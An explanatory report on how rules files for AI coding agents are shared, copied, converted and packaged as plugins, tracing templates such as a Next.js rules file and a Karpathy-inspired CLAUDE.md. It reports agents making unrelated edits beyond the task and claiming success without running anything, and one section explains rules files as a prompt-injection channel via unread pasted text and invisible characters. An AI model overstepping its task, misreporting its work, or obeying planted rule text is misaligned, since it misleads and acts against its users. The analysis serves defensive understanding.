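# Shared collections of rules for AI coding agents, and how the rules spread

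## What rules files are and how people come to share them

A coding agent is an AI tool that works on the code in a software project, partly on its own. Well-known examples are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs commands and reports back. Most of these tools load a rules file, a text file of standing instructions, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the same preferences with every request.

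Many developers copy a template instead of writing this file themselves. A template is a rules file or set of rules that somebody has published for others to use. An agent acts on copied instructions as readily as on those its user wrote, so it matters how similar the instructions in unrelated projects have become and whether the person who pasted a file has seen everything in it.

### What the file does

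A language model keeps no memory from one answer to the next. Cursor therefore puts the text of the applicable rules at the start of the context, according to its documentation page *Rules*. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, including rules files, code and the user's request.

Suppose (the example is invented) that a small Python program for a lending library comes with this file:

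```
# Project instructions
- Add type hints to every function.
- Store dates as text in the form 2026-10-07.
- Run `pytest` before reporting that a task is finished.
- Never edit files in the `generated/` folder.
```

The developer asks for a function that records the day a member returned a book. Without the file, the agent will probably write a function that works, but it may not fit the project. The agent may store the date as a count of seconds, leave out the type hints (labels for the kind of value a function takes and returns) and stop before running the tests. With the file, the agent should include type hints, store the date in the format the rest of the program uses, and run the tests at the end.

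Nothing forces the model to follow a rules file. Anthropic describes Claude Code's rules file as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises developers to keep the file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. To rule out an action, a developer has to use a hook, a script that Claude Code runs regardless of what the model decides. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, a post from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, similarly describes Cursor's rules as strong guidance that the model can still drift from.

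Each tool loads rules files differently. Claude Code reads the rules files in the folder where the developer starts it and in every folder above, and joins them into one text. It loads the rules files in a subfolder only when the agent opens something there.

A file can also fail to load without anyone noticing. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, put an unusual word into a rules file in an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude Code for the word. With usage reporting switched off, the tool skipped the file and gave no warning. Anthropic says this behaviour ended in version 2.1.281, but the test takes little effort and works for any rules file.

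### From one file to several formats

Cursor's first format was a single file called .cursorrules, with no prescribed structure. For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 of these files from GitHub, the largest public host of code repositories (project folders with their history of changes). Apart from one file from May 2023, the oldest dates from April 2024, and the numbers rose from the middle of that year. The sample file in their paper begins by calling the model an expert in four web technologies, then lists short points about style and naming.

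Cursor made the format legacy in February 2025. Its replacement is a folder, .cursor/rules, that holds any number of small .mdc files. Each file starts with a header of up to three fields: a description, a file pattern and a switch that makes the rule always apply. Depending on the header, Cursor loads the rule in every chat, when the agent works with a matching file (such as any file ending in .tsx), when the agent judges from the description that the rule is relevant, or only when the developer names it. These details are still changing. The March 2026 edition of Cursor's *Rules* page allowed plain .md files in this folder, but the August edition states that Cursor ignores them. A rule copied as a .md file in the spring could therefore stop working in the summer, even if its text hadn't changed.

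Other tools use different file names. Claude Code, released in February 2025, reads CLAUDE.md. GitHub Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md, which began to appear in projects in 2024. AGENTS.md started at OpenAI as the file for Codex and became a convention for all tools. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) dates the file's adoption in Codex to May 2025 and its specification to August 2025. Claude Code did not support AGENTS.md until version 2.1.277, in September 2026, and by default it reads the file only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it.

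The formats are now mostly interchangeable. Copilot accepts CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md alongside its own file, and Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md, according to its *Rules*, a shorter help page under the same title. In 2024, a template written for one product had to be converted before it was useful in another, but now the same text works in several without editing.

### Personal, team and project rules

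A project rule is stored in the repository, so everyone who downloads the repository gets it. A personal rule applies to all of one developer's projects. Anthropic keeps personal files in the user's home folder. Cursor stores personal rules either on the user's account, which makes them available on a new machine, or in a local folder, which does not.

Team rules come from an employer. In Claude Code, an IT department can install a central CLAUDE.md on every machine. Anthropic suggests using it for content such as coding standards and security policies. Cursor keeps team rules on its own servers, where an administrator can make them compulsory, and changes reach all members automatically.

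The tools handle conflicting rules differently. Cursor ranks team rules above project rules and project rules above personal ones. Claude Code loads personal rules before project rules but gives neither priority, so the model may follow either.

Researchers who search GitHub find almost only project rules, so a template that thousands of people pasted into their personal settings would barely appear in the public counts.

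### How a rule reaches a new project

The simplest way to share a rules file is to copy and paste it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a recommended rules file and tells readers to copy the content into whichever file their agent uses. Pasted copies don't update when the version on GitHub changes, so users get corrections only if they paste the file again. AWS also calls the file a starting point and suggests additions such as a default region or a naming scheme, and each edit makes the file harder to replace later. Cursor's documentation mentions crowdsourced collections as a source of rules, and the Notre Dame post recommends one of them, cursor.directory. It is hard to know how often people return to the source. Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of .cursorrules files never changed after their creation, but that figure covers original files as well as copies.

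**Forking or cloning** somebody else's project also copies any rules file in it, perhaps without the developer noticing. A clone is a download of a repository with its history, and a fork is a copy under another GitHub account. Both keep a link to the source, so the developer can get corrections by fetching the newer version. A developer who takes only the files and starts a fresh history loses that link.

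**Starter kits.** Some companies offer a program that sets up a new project, including its rules file. Zuplo, which sells software for managing programming interfaces, describes its own in *How to Make AI Coding Agents Understand Your API Gateway* (2026). The program writes an AGENTS.md of a few lines, whose main instruction is to read the documentation inside the installed Zuplo package before doing any work. The file is copied only once, but the documentation changes whenever the developer updates the package. A supplier can therefore correct or otherwise change what the agent reads without changing the rules file, and a developer who reviews only that file won't see the difference.

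Cursor can import rules directly from a GitHub repository. In March 2026, Cursor promised that "imported rules stay synced with their source repository" and that updates would appear automatically. By August, Cursor had removed that sentence from the page, but it still said the tool would "pull and sync" the rules into a folder named after their source. The folder name shows where the rules came from, but it would be unwise to rely on automatic corrections.

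A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. A skill copied by hand has no more connection to its source than pasted text, but one installed as part of a plugin stays connected to its supplier. Tools install plugins from a catalogue, which Claude Code calls a "marketplace". According to Anthropic's changelog entry of 9 November 2026, when a company prescribes a marketplace, Claude Code uses that marketplace to reinstall the plugins it lists. The entry doesn't establish whether an individual's plugins update automatically. Automatic updates also carry a risk, because they deliver harmful changes as quickly as fixes.

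A developer who switches tools can carry over the old rules. According to the blog KernelTalks, one setting makes Claude Code's set-up command read the rules files of Cursor, Copilot and other tools while it drafts a CLAUDE.md, and another command copies an existing AGENTS.md across. The project then holds two versions of the same rules, and a correction to one doesn't reach the other. A one-line CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md avoids this. Many projects use such pointers. Galster and colleagues counted 497 references from one rules file to another, 301 of them from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md. A pointer keeps the files inside a project consistent, but it doesn't restore a lost link to an outside template.

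Developers can ask a model to write their rules, and both Cursor and Claude Code have a command for this. Claude Code's command examines the code and records the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. The resulting rules have no source to link to and no upstream author to correct them, though a developer can run the command again to get suggested improvements. Model-written files make copying harder to study, because two developers who give the same model the same task may get similar lines without having seen each other's files.

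### How many projects have such files

The largest count comes from *GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan of the University of Mons in Belgium. They started on 1 July 2026 with 165,281 GitHub repositories that were at least a year old, were not forks, and had at least 300 commits (saved sets of changes), including at least one in the past year. They searched each repository's history for file names that six coding agents use, and found matches in 27,717. Of these, 26,577 still had such a file in their latest version, about 16% of all the repositories examined.

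Their 142,294 file histories, with 401,873 revisions, cover skills and descriptions of subagents (helper agents with narrow jobs) as well as rules files. Rules files made up 58,372 of the 111,727 files in the latest versions. CLAUDE.md and its variants accounted for 36.7% of those and AGENTS.md for 35.1%, with Copilot's and Cursor's formats well behind. Growth was slow until June 2025, sped up that month and again in December, and eased slightly after April 2026. To check that file names reliably showed what the files were, the three researchers read 666 files chosen at random, and none of the three judged any file to be something else.

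Galster and colleagues studied which of eight ways of configuring an agent serious software projects use. Their criteria included at least two contributors, an open-source licence and a creation date before 2024, and they used a language model to filter out repositories that didn't look like engineered software. Of the remaining 32,564 repositories, 2,853 (just under 9%) had some configuration for a coding agent in February 2026. Among those, 2,586 had rules files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, with 4,768 files in total. Only 158 repositories had skills, and 85.5% of those skills consisted of an instruction file with no scripts or reference material.

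The filters differ too much to conclude from 9% in February and 16% in July that use nearly doubled in five months, though the Mons curves leave no doubt that growth was fast. The same problem affects the figures for skills, which appear in about 6% of the configured repositories in the earlier study and 25% in the later one. Some unknown part of that gap comes from the choice of projects.

Both datasets leave out small projects and forks, where rules files spread without anyone choosing them, which limits their use for studying copying. Sun and colleagues set no minimum size, and half of the repositories in their .cursorrules collection had 29 commits or fewer. Most of that collection would have fallen below the Mons threshold of 300. If people paste templates most freely in hobby projects and first attempts, which seems plausible, the two datasets miss much of the copying.

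Neither study set out to measure how many files are copies, but Cardoen and colleagues counted section headings and found "project overview" in 16.7% of rules files and "architecture" in 15.3%. They note that the toolmakers' examples use such headings, so a shared outline is weak evidence that one project copied its rules from another.

### Why a rules file is a special case of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads to make the model follow the instructions of someone other than its user. A typical example is a web page containing instructions addressed to an agent that opens it during a task.

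An agent should treat a web page as material for its task and take no orders from it. That principle doesn't help with a rules file, because the tool loads the file so that the agent will obey it. A rule that the developer read and wanted looks the same to the model as one the developer pasted in without reading.

The tools' safeguards depend on assumptions about who wrote the rules. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md tries to import a file from outside the working folder. Anthropic describes this as protection from files that other people commit to a shared project. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code loads imports in the user's personal rules without asking, on the grounds that these are "files you wrote yourself". That description is wrong for a developer who filled the personal file from a public collection.

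Reading a rules file before using it helps, but the text a person sees can differ from the text the model receives. Claude Code strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so a developer may see notes that the model never gets. Invisible characters are more worrying because the model can receive text that the developer's editor doesn't display.

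## Awesome-cursorrules and cursor.directory: the first large collections

In 2024, the website cursor.directory and the GitHub repository awesome-cursorrules gave Cursor users places to look for shared rules. They started about three weeks apart, and several later collections and tools took their material from one or the other.

### How they began

Pontus Abrahamsson and Viktor Hofte made cursor.directory. Abrahamsson announced it under the username pontusab on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new software. He said they had built it "during a Saturday hack night" and invited readers to send in their own rules. Ecosyste.ms' *cursor.directory*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists the repository as created on 24 August 2024, a Saturday, and Product Hunt's *Cursor Directory* (2024) gives the launch date as 26 August.

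When a reader asked which rules he had found useful, Abrahamsson answered that he had only used Cursor for TypeScript, Next.js and the like, and that his rules helped it write code in his preferred way. (TypeScript is JavaScript, the main language of web pages, with type labels added. Next.js is a framework, or ready-made structure, for building websites.)

The GitHub user PatrickJS created awesome-cursorrules on 16 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome CursorRules*. GitHub users customarily call a hand-picked list "awesome". Three days later the list had 129 entries and a link to cursor.directory. Hardly anyone could write and test 129 sets of rules in three days, so PatrickJS had presumably gathered most of them from elsewhere.

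The repository had 660 stars on 12 October 2024. About ten months after its creation it had 31,776, according to SourcePulse's *awesome-cursorrules by PatrickJS*. Star History's *PatrickJS/awesome-cursorrules* gives about 41,000 for 28 October 2026, so more than three quarters of the stars date from the first ten months. Growth has slowed to 84 new stars in the latest week on record, and nobody changed the repository's contents that week.

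GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Each account can star a repository once, and the star stays until the user removes it. The 41,000 stars give a rough idea of how many people came across the collection and liked the look of it at some point in two years. They don't show how many of those people copied a rule, or which one, and they leave out everybody who copied without logging in.

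Star counts can be a misleading way to compare the two collections, because people who wanted a rule from cursor.directory went to the website and had little reason to visit its repository. That repository had 2,077 stars in early January 2025 and 3,540 in *directories*, a later summary of its contribution guide. Awesome-cursorrules had many times more, but the difference doesn't show which collection supplied more rules.

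### How a rule gets in, and how a user takes it away

PatrickJS uses GitHub's ordinary procedure for outside contributions. According to the early README, the repository's front page, a contributor forks the repository, creates a folder named after the technology and puts the .cursorrules file inside. The contributor then adds a link under the right heading of the README and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. The repository also has its own .cursorrules file containing contribution guidelines, so Cursor's agent already has them when someone uses it to prepare a contribution.

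The only review is whatever the maintainer does before accepting a change. The commit history in Morph's *Configuration files that enhance Cursor AI editor experience with custom rules* shows that sixteen outside changes went in on 24 June 2025, after none since 20 March. They included rules for Salesforce, Kotlin and the TYPO3 publishing system, along with a few small corrections. The dates don't show how carefully anyone read the files, but it's unlikely that anyone tried every change in a project first.

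Cursor.directory at first took contributions in much the same way. A contributor forked the repository and added a file with a title, a short name for the web address, tags, the rule's text and an author. The guide included a request to test prompts before opening a pull request, but no field for the results.

By 2026 the site had a submission page for plugins. In July, Chris Bellairs asked on Cursor's forum about a plugin he had submitted. The reply in Bellairs (2026), *Cursor plugin submission*, directed him to that page as the home for community work and said it moved much faster than Cursor's own catalogue. Part of the reason is probably that submissions there are checked less. When another user asked about this in April, in Msusu's *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, Cursor's representative replied that items on cursor.directory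 do not go through the review that the company gives its own catalogue, although it would remove anything harmful.

Copying a rule from either collection has always been easy. PatrickJS told users to copy a file into the project's main folder and adapt it, or to install an extension that lists the rules in the editor and downloads the one they pick. The early advice on cursor.directory was to paste the text into a .cursorrules file and then tell the agent in the chat to follow it. Later the site had buttons marked "Copy" and "Add to Cursor". According to Cursor's reply to Msusu, each is a one-time action, and an author can't push later changes to people who have already added the rule.

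Both collections keep the author's name outside the text that people copy. Awesome-cursorrules puts credit in an optional README beside the rules file, and cursor.directory had a separate field for it. A user who copies only the rules loses the name, and the awesome-cursorrules licence (CC0, which gives up the author's rights as far as the law allows) doesn't require anyone to credit the author.

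### Ranking

Awesome-cursorrules sorts its entries by subject but doesn't rank them, so a newcomer gets little help in choosing. In the early list, 14 of the 34 entries under front-end frameworks began with "Next.js", and two entries under another heading were both titled "Python (FastAPI)".

Cursor.directory ranks its entries "by what's trending". In Cursor Directory's *Extend Cursor with community plugins*, as the page stood on 7 October 2026, a number appears beside each entry:

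| Entry | Figure shown |
|---|---|
| Next.js | 39.9k |
| Front End | 34.1k |
| Expo (mobile apps) | 18k |
| FastAPI (Python web services) | 13k |
| Java | 9.2k |

The first fifty places include 33 entries for rules, whose figures total about 216,000. Next.js, Front End and Expo make up 43% of that total. The median entry's figure is 3,500, less than a tenth of that of Next.js.

The site prints the figure without a unit, so it could count installs, copies or page views. Anthropic, by contrast, labels the figures in its own plugin directory "installs". Copies of the page from different dates suggest only that the total is cumulative. The figure for Cursor Directory's *Next.js* entry rose from 37,000 on 11 June 2026 to 38,800 on 5 August, 39,300 on 4 September and 40,300 on 30 October, an increase of about 23 a day. The entry is a bundle of nine rules with a single figure and several "Add to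 Cursor" buttons, so the number can't be credited to any one template.

Ranking by popularity favours entries that are already popular. In an invented example, a site sorts templates by total users and lists two equally good ones for the same framework. Out of every 100 visitors, 70 take whichever is listed first, and 30 read both and split evenly. The first template therefore gains 85 users and the second gains 15. The next day's visitors see the same order, and the gap widens. If the second template had arrived first, it would have gained the 85 users instead. After a year, the totals look like the judgement of thousands of developers, but most of them never compared the two templates.

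"Trending" should soften this by rewarding recent activity. On 7 October it did so for the first four places, where Java ranked above three connectors to outside services with figures of 21, 26 and 8. From fifth place on, however, the rules entries appeared in exact order of their totals, as they did on 30 October. An author with a new template can therefore compete for a few places at the top, but the entries below them are ranked by total.

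It is harder to say how much the ordering has added to Next.js's lead. Between the two October listings, Next.js gained about 400, more than any other rules entry in the top fifty, while Java, in first place, gained about 200. That fits the feedback described above, but a widely used framework would have the highest figure under any ordering. To separate the two effects, the site would have to show the entries in different orders to different visitors.

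According to Star History, awesome-cursorrules reached second place in January 2025 and again in March on GitHub's trending page, which lists repositories that are attracting attention. Each visitor from that page who starred the repository made it look more established to the next visitor.

### One template and its variants

The template *Next.js React TypeScript Cursor Rules* is distinctive enough to trace from place to place. A repost gives the full text and credits it to Abrahamsson. The template opens with "You are an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, Next.js App Router" and names four more web technologies. It then gives 25 short instructions under seven headings and ends by referring the agent to the Next.js documentation.

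Much of it is general advice about style, such as writing concise code, choosing descriptive names and avoiding repetition. The performance rules are more technical and require the agent to do as much work as possible on the server, so that the visitor's browser has less to load. A few lines only make sense as one developer's habits. For example, the agent must use nuqs, a small library that stores a page's state in its web address, even if the project doesn't need it.

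Three details make copies easy to recognise:

- The example of a folder name is "components/auth-wizard". Nothing depends on this choice, so two authors are unlikely to hit on it independently.
- The template prescribes nuqs, although there are other ways to do the same job.
- It asks the agent to minimise "setState" in a list where a React programmer would expect "useState". (React is the library under Next.js.) The name setState belongs above all to React's older class style, which the template tells the agent to avoid.

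Shared oddities of this kind are better evidence of copying than shared good sense. Many people would tell an agent to write concise code.

The template was very probably in awesome-cursorrules by 19 September 2024, within three days of the repository's creation, and this is the earliest date for it. On that day the list had a folder whose name began "typescript-nodejs-nextjs-react-ui-css". PromptHub, a website for sharing prompts, has an entry with the matching name *typescript-nodejs-nextjs-react-ui-css-cursorrules*, which contains the opening of Abrahamsson's text word for word. PromptHub had imported more than 130 rules from a GitHub repository.

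Copies soon omitted Abrahamsson's name. PromptHub's entry carries the CC0 licence. Cache Directory's *Next.js App Router Rules* (2025) has the same opening and names cursor.directory as its source, but lists the author as "community" and the licence as MIT, which, unlike CC0, requires credit.

Other people changed the text. Version 0.4.0 of lism, a package on npm, the public JavaScript registry, contains an undated variant with the line *You are an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, Next.js App Router, React, Redux*. It keeps auth-wizard and setState but leaves out nuqs. It adds sections on accessibility, translation and error handling, and begins with general instructions, such as to write out a plan and "Confirm, then write code!" The additions are not entirely consistent. One instruction is to write "performant" (fast) code, the next is to put readability ahead of speed, and the original's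 performance rules remain further down.

Cursor.directory itself has a variant, *Standard.js*, for people who prefer plain JavaScript. It keeps auth-wizard and nuqs, replaces the TypeScript rules, and has "useState" where the original has "setState". It also has the same error-handling section as the lism file, including the advice to put the "happy path" (the case where nothing goes wrong) last in a function. Abrahamsson's version has no such section. One variant may have copied the section from the other, but it seems more likely that both took it from a third text, because PromptHub quotes nearly the same lines from a Python template. People evidently copy sections between templates as well as whole files, so a rules file can have several sources.

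Some versions have changed so much that a search for identical lines would find only part of them. ClaudSkills' *Next.js React TypeScript* repackages the template as a skill and rewords it lightly, changing "avoid classes" to "steer clear of classes". Shipixen, which sells a starter kit for websites, includes a rule that opens with nearly the same list of technologies and has the same first heading, though these similarities alone are weak evidence that it came from the template.

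Another version, PromptHub's *typescript-code-convention-cursorrules-prompt-file*, has the expert sentence and ten headings, from naming conventions to performance, but no rules under any of them. Somebody lost the contents at an unknown step. A user who judged the entry by its title and description would expect coding standards, but the agent would receive a list of topics.

The sample file in the study by Sun and colleagues resembles this family, but it names four technologies, while Abrahamsson names seven. Its expert role followed by style rules is too common a pattern to establish descent. The three details above would be a better test of descent.

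### The 879 .mdc files and other converters

When Cursor replaced .cursorrules with .mdc files in February 2025, the collections were left full of templates in a legacy format. The forum user sanjeed5 offered a remedy in *Created a collection of 879 .mdc Cursor Rules files for you all*. sanjeed5 had generated the files with a script that sent the contents of awesome-cursorrules to a language model and saved the output, so they were not the large new body of rules that the title suggests.

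Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-cursor-rules-mdc* preserves the README and dates the repository to 17 February 2025. The script, which needed a key for Google's Gemini model, passed each file in the rules folder of awesome-cursorrules to the model with instructions based on Cursor's documentation. It wrote .mdc files both beside the originals and in a new set of folders. The script tried again if the model failed to answer, and skipped any file that still failed. A second script compared the source and output folders and reported on the conversion.

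A .cursorrules file has no header specifying when Cursor should load each rule, so the model had to decide. It also split long files by topic. In uithub's *awesome-cursorrules*, a list of the repository's files from June 2025, the folder for the app framework Flutter has one .cursorrules file and six .mdc files, for subjects such as performance and testing. The 879 files therefore represent far fewer independent sets of rules. sanjeed5 had offered PatrickJS the converted files in a pull request, and their presence in the original repository suggests that he accepted them.

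Another forum user asked how sanjeed5 had checked the results. sanjeed5 replied that the files were only as good as the originals and the model's handling of them, and that with so many kinds of project, he or she couldn't be sure all were the best rules. The README describes no step in which a person compares the meaning of a converted rule with its source. That is understandable for one person's free collection, but the figure of 879 doesn't show how many of the rules anyone had tried.

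In March 2025 sanjeed5 added a command-line tool for finding and downloading the files. By February 2026 the same forum had a converter called Rule-porter for the opposite direction, from .mdc to CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or Copilot's format. The .mdc header is hard to convert because a plain CLAUDE.md applies as a whole. A rule that Cursor loaded only for test files may then be loaded all the time, unless the converter states the limit in words.

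Other developers avoid conversion by delivering rules to several tools at once. *pekral/cursor-rules*, a package for the web server language PHP, installs one set of rules and skills for Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. It can copy each file into the project or link to the file in the package. Linked files change whenever the package does, but copies stay the same until somebody runs the installer again.

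npm's *Agent Rules MCP* does without a local file altogether. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data.) The agent fetches rules from a GitHub repository when the user asks for them, and the description names awesome-cursorrules as a suitable source. The user always gets the current version, but the project keeps no record of which text the agent followed last week.

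### From pasted text to plugins

Cursor introduced plugins with version 2.5 on 17 February 2026, according to the date of Colin's thread on the company's forum. A plugin can hold rules, skills, subagents, hooks and connections to outside services, and the user installs it in one step. Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents* also announced a marketplace with AWS, Figma, Stripe and others as its first partners. Two weeks later, Cursor added private marketplaces for teams. An administrator can mark a plugin there as required, and Cursor then installs it for everyone in the chosen group, according to Cursor's *Plugins* documentation.

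For users of shared rules, the largest change is in how the rules are updated after installation. Cursor told Msusu that it reviews each update to a marketplace plugin by hand, which *Marketplace security* also states, and that the editor then fetches the new version without asking. The editor replaces the whole plugin folder, so users lose any changes they made there. As of Cursor's reply in April 2026, users could not stay on a particular version or check whether theirs was the latest. Anyone who wanted to adapt a plugin had to fork its repository and maintain the fork.

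Marketplace plugins stay up to date, but users can't easily remove a line they don't want, such as the one about nuqs. The early collections had the opposite trade-off. PatrickJS told people to copy a file and customise it, which meant they had to maintain it themselves.

Cursor.directory has adopted the word "plugin" without most of the technology behind it. Its front page now offers community plugins, and its old rules appear there in bundles, with descriptions such as "Next.js rules and best practices for Cursor". A script seems to have created the bundles by grouping the rules by tag. One is titled "Htmlandcss", and another has the framework Gatsby misspelled as "Gastby". Pressing "Add to Cursor" still gives the user a copy that never updates, whereas a publisher can revise a packaged plugin after it is installed. Two developers who both have "the Next.js plugin" may therefore have quite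 different things.

Plugins also make the spread of rules harder to trace. Cursor users can install a plugin for all their work, and its rules are then as hard to find on GitHub as other personal rules. By contrast, someone who pasted a template into a public project in 2024 left a file there that anyone could find, with auth-wizard in it.

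## The CLAUDE.md file based on Andrej Karpathy's remarks

The best-known rules file of 2026 is a 65-line CLAUDE.md with general advice on how an agent should work. Its repository collected more than five times as many stars in nine months as awesome-cursorrules has in two years. Andrej Karpathy didn't write the file, though developers often call it Karpathy's CLAUDE.md.

### From a post to a file

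Karpathy is a co-founder of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla. On 26 January 2026, he posted notes on X after several weeks of using Claude Code heavily. A Hacker News discussion started the same day (bigwheels, 2026) quotes his passage on the faults of coding agents. He wrote that they make wrong assumptions and carry on without checking, overcomplicate code, and sometimes change or delete comments and code unrelated to the task. He added that all this happened despite "a few simple attempts to fix it via instructions in CLAUDE.md".

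Jiayuan Chang, known on GitHub as forrestchang, created the repository andrej-karpathy-skills the next day. That date comes from Agentpedia (2026), a guide that took its figures from GitHub's data. Chang turned the complaints into instructions and worded the rules himself, as MCP Directory's *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md, Annotated* (2026) also explains, though it misdates Karpathy's post to late 2025. Neither Karpathy nor Anthropic has endorsed the file, according to Agentpedia.

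Chang was therefore trying to fix the faults with the same method that Karpathy had just reported as unsuccessful. The file may still work, since Karpathy called his own attempts "simple" and Chang's rules may be better.

### The four principles

Suppose the developer of the invented lending-library program asks the agent to "add a borrowing limit". An agent with all the faults on Karpathy's list might choose a limit of five books without asking, build a system of limits for several kinds of member, tidy up a neighboring function, and report success without running anything. Each of Chang's four principles would change part of this behavior.

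**Think before coding** addresses the silent assumptions. The agent should state its assumptions, present the alternatives if a request has more than one reading, and stop to ask if something is unclear. Here it would ask how many books a member may borrow and whether reserved books count.

**Simplicity first** is meant to prevent overcomplicated code. Karpathy described agents that wrote 1,000 lines and cut them to 100 as soon as he objected. Chang rules out unrequested features, general-purpose structures for code used only once, and error handling for impossible situations. The library program needs only one number and one comparison before it records a loan.

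The **surgical changes** rule covers edits outside the task. Ahmed (2026), in *Karpathy CLAUDE.md Skills*, describes asking Claude Code for a one-line fix and getting a 214-line change that included four unrelated refactors (rewrites meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged). Under Chang's rules, the agent should leave neighbouring functions alone even if their style is odd, mention old unused code without deleting it, and clean up only what its own change made unnecessary.

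Unlike the other rules, **goal-driven execution** comes from a remark Karpathy made about a strength of agents. They are very good at repeating a task until they meet a specific goal, so he advised people to supply success criteria. The rule addresses vague requests. Given "add a borrowing limit", the agent would write a test in which a member who has reached the limit tries to borrow another book, and then work on the program until the test passed.

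Chang opens the file with a warning that the rules favour caution over speed, and tells the agent to use its judgement on trivial tasks, which leaves the agent to decide what is trivial. MCP Directory points out cases where the rules do harm or don't fit. In code that handles payments, a situation that looked impossible may turn out to be a security hole. A team modernising an old program wants the refactoring that Chang forbids, and a change to the look of a page often has no test to pass. An agent that works unattended has nobody to answer its questions.

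### Rules for any project

The framework templates of 2024 prescribed specific technologies, so each framework needed its own. Abrahamsson's template for Next.js, for example, is useless to somebody who writes PHP. Chang's file names no language, library or command, so anyone who uses a coding agent can add the same text to any project.

The disadvantage is that the file contains nothing about the user's own project, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone, and Chang tells users to merge it with their own instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of popular GitHub projects and found project knowledge in 86.2% of the instruction sets (a set is a project's two files taken together). Most of the 16 content categories in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto,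 Islam and colleagues, 2026) are also about the project, such as build, architecture and test commands.

General rules may also repeat instructions the agent already has. Toolmakers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any rules file. If the system prompt already includes an instruction to keep changes small, Chang's third principle adds little.

### Versions and repackaged copies

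The repository holds the same rules in three forms, which load differently. The CLAUDE.md applies throughout the project that contains it. The Cursor version, an .mdc file, is set to load in every chat. The Claude Code plugin contains a skill called karpathy-guidelines, which the agent loads for tasks it identifies as writing, reviewing or refactoring code. Installing the plugin makes the rules available in all of a user's projects.

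The README also has a Chinese translation. The last change to the repository, on 20 April 2026, updated a translation to match the original. By 22 May the repository had moved from Chang's account to an organisation called multica-ai, and its README now advertises the maintainer's Multica project. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one.

Other people have repackaged the text:

- SourceForge's *Karpathy Skills* is a mirror on an older site for open-source software.
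- Open Skill Index's *Trending-skills andrej-karpathy-skills-claude* wraps the file in a new description that calls it "battle-tested", without giving any tests.
- skills.sh's *karpathy-guidelines* lists multica-ai as the repository but labels the skill as originally from szkocot, a different GitHub user. A newcomer would credit the wrong person.
- Agentpedia offers an extended version with twelve rules, the first four of them Chang's.

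*mimeo* (2026), a research project that automatically compiles experts' public statements into skills, also has an "Andrej Karpathy" skill. Its text differs from the CLAUDE.md file and includes principles such as building a system from scratch to understand it.

### How far it spread

Agentpedia, a third-party guide, lists 226,645 stars and 22,632 forks for 30 October 2026. This is a secondhand source, but it is consistent with earlier counts from Star History's *forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills* (2026), the personal wiki jc-aiwiki (2026) and *Karpathy Guidelines* in the skills directory Claude Marketplaces. The table's last column is calculated from the counts, starting on 27 January.

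| Date in 2026 | Stars | Source | New stars per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | 88,800 | Star History | about 990 |
| 22 May | 146,000 | jc-aiwiki | about 2,300 |
| 14 July | 191,700 | Claude Marketplaces | about 860 |
| 30 October | 226,645 | Agentpedia | about 320 |

The file gained stars much faster in the spring than the averages suggest. plzai (2026), in *How a Markdown File Hit 16K Stars*, reported on 23 April that it had gained 16,500 stars in less than a week. Clauday's undated *A Single CLAUDE.md File Just Hit 46K Stars* ranks it first on GitHub's trending page, with 9,646 new stars in one day. Even at that pace, going from 16,500 to 88,800 stars would take over a week, so plzai's figure was probably out of date when the post appeared. About 138,000 of the stars came after 27 April, by which time the repository had stopped changing.

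Claude Marketplaces counted 17,900 installs in July, roughly one for every eleven of the 191,700 stars. The number of users could be much higher, since anyone can download the CLAUDE.md or paste its text without being counted. It could also be lower, because some people may not have kept the skill after installing it.

Zarzycki's census gives some idea of how often serious projects include the text. It covers 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026 and has 5,998 instruction sets for analysis. In 32 of these sets, about 0.5%, Zarzycki found "a common set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents". That description fits Chang's file, though it would fit others as well. Thirty-two is a small number for the most popular template of its kind, even given that the census leaves out small projects, personal settings and plugins, where one would expect most copies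 of a general-purpose file to be.

### The part played by the name

MCP Directory thinks the repository became popular mostly because of its name, which led people searching for Karpathy and Claude Code to it. This is plausible. His post had about 7.7 million views according to jc-aiwiki, and news sites reported on it, including The Decoder in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. A well-known name also matters more for this kind of file than for a framework template. A Next.js developer can read a Next.js template and see whether the advice is sound, but nobody can tell from reading "state your assumptions" whether an agent will behave differently, so people have to judge the advice by who seems to endorse it.

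Some people were misinformed about Karpathy's connection to the file. gentic.news claimed that he had been "quietly sharing his CLAUDE.md setup" and that it saved developers "millions of tokens" (the units of text that a model processes and users pay for). A reader would conclude that Karpathy uses the file every day with great success, but he had written that his own instructions hadn't solved the problem.

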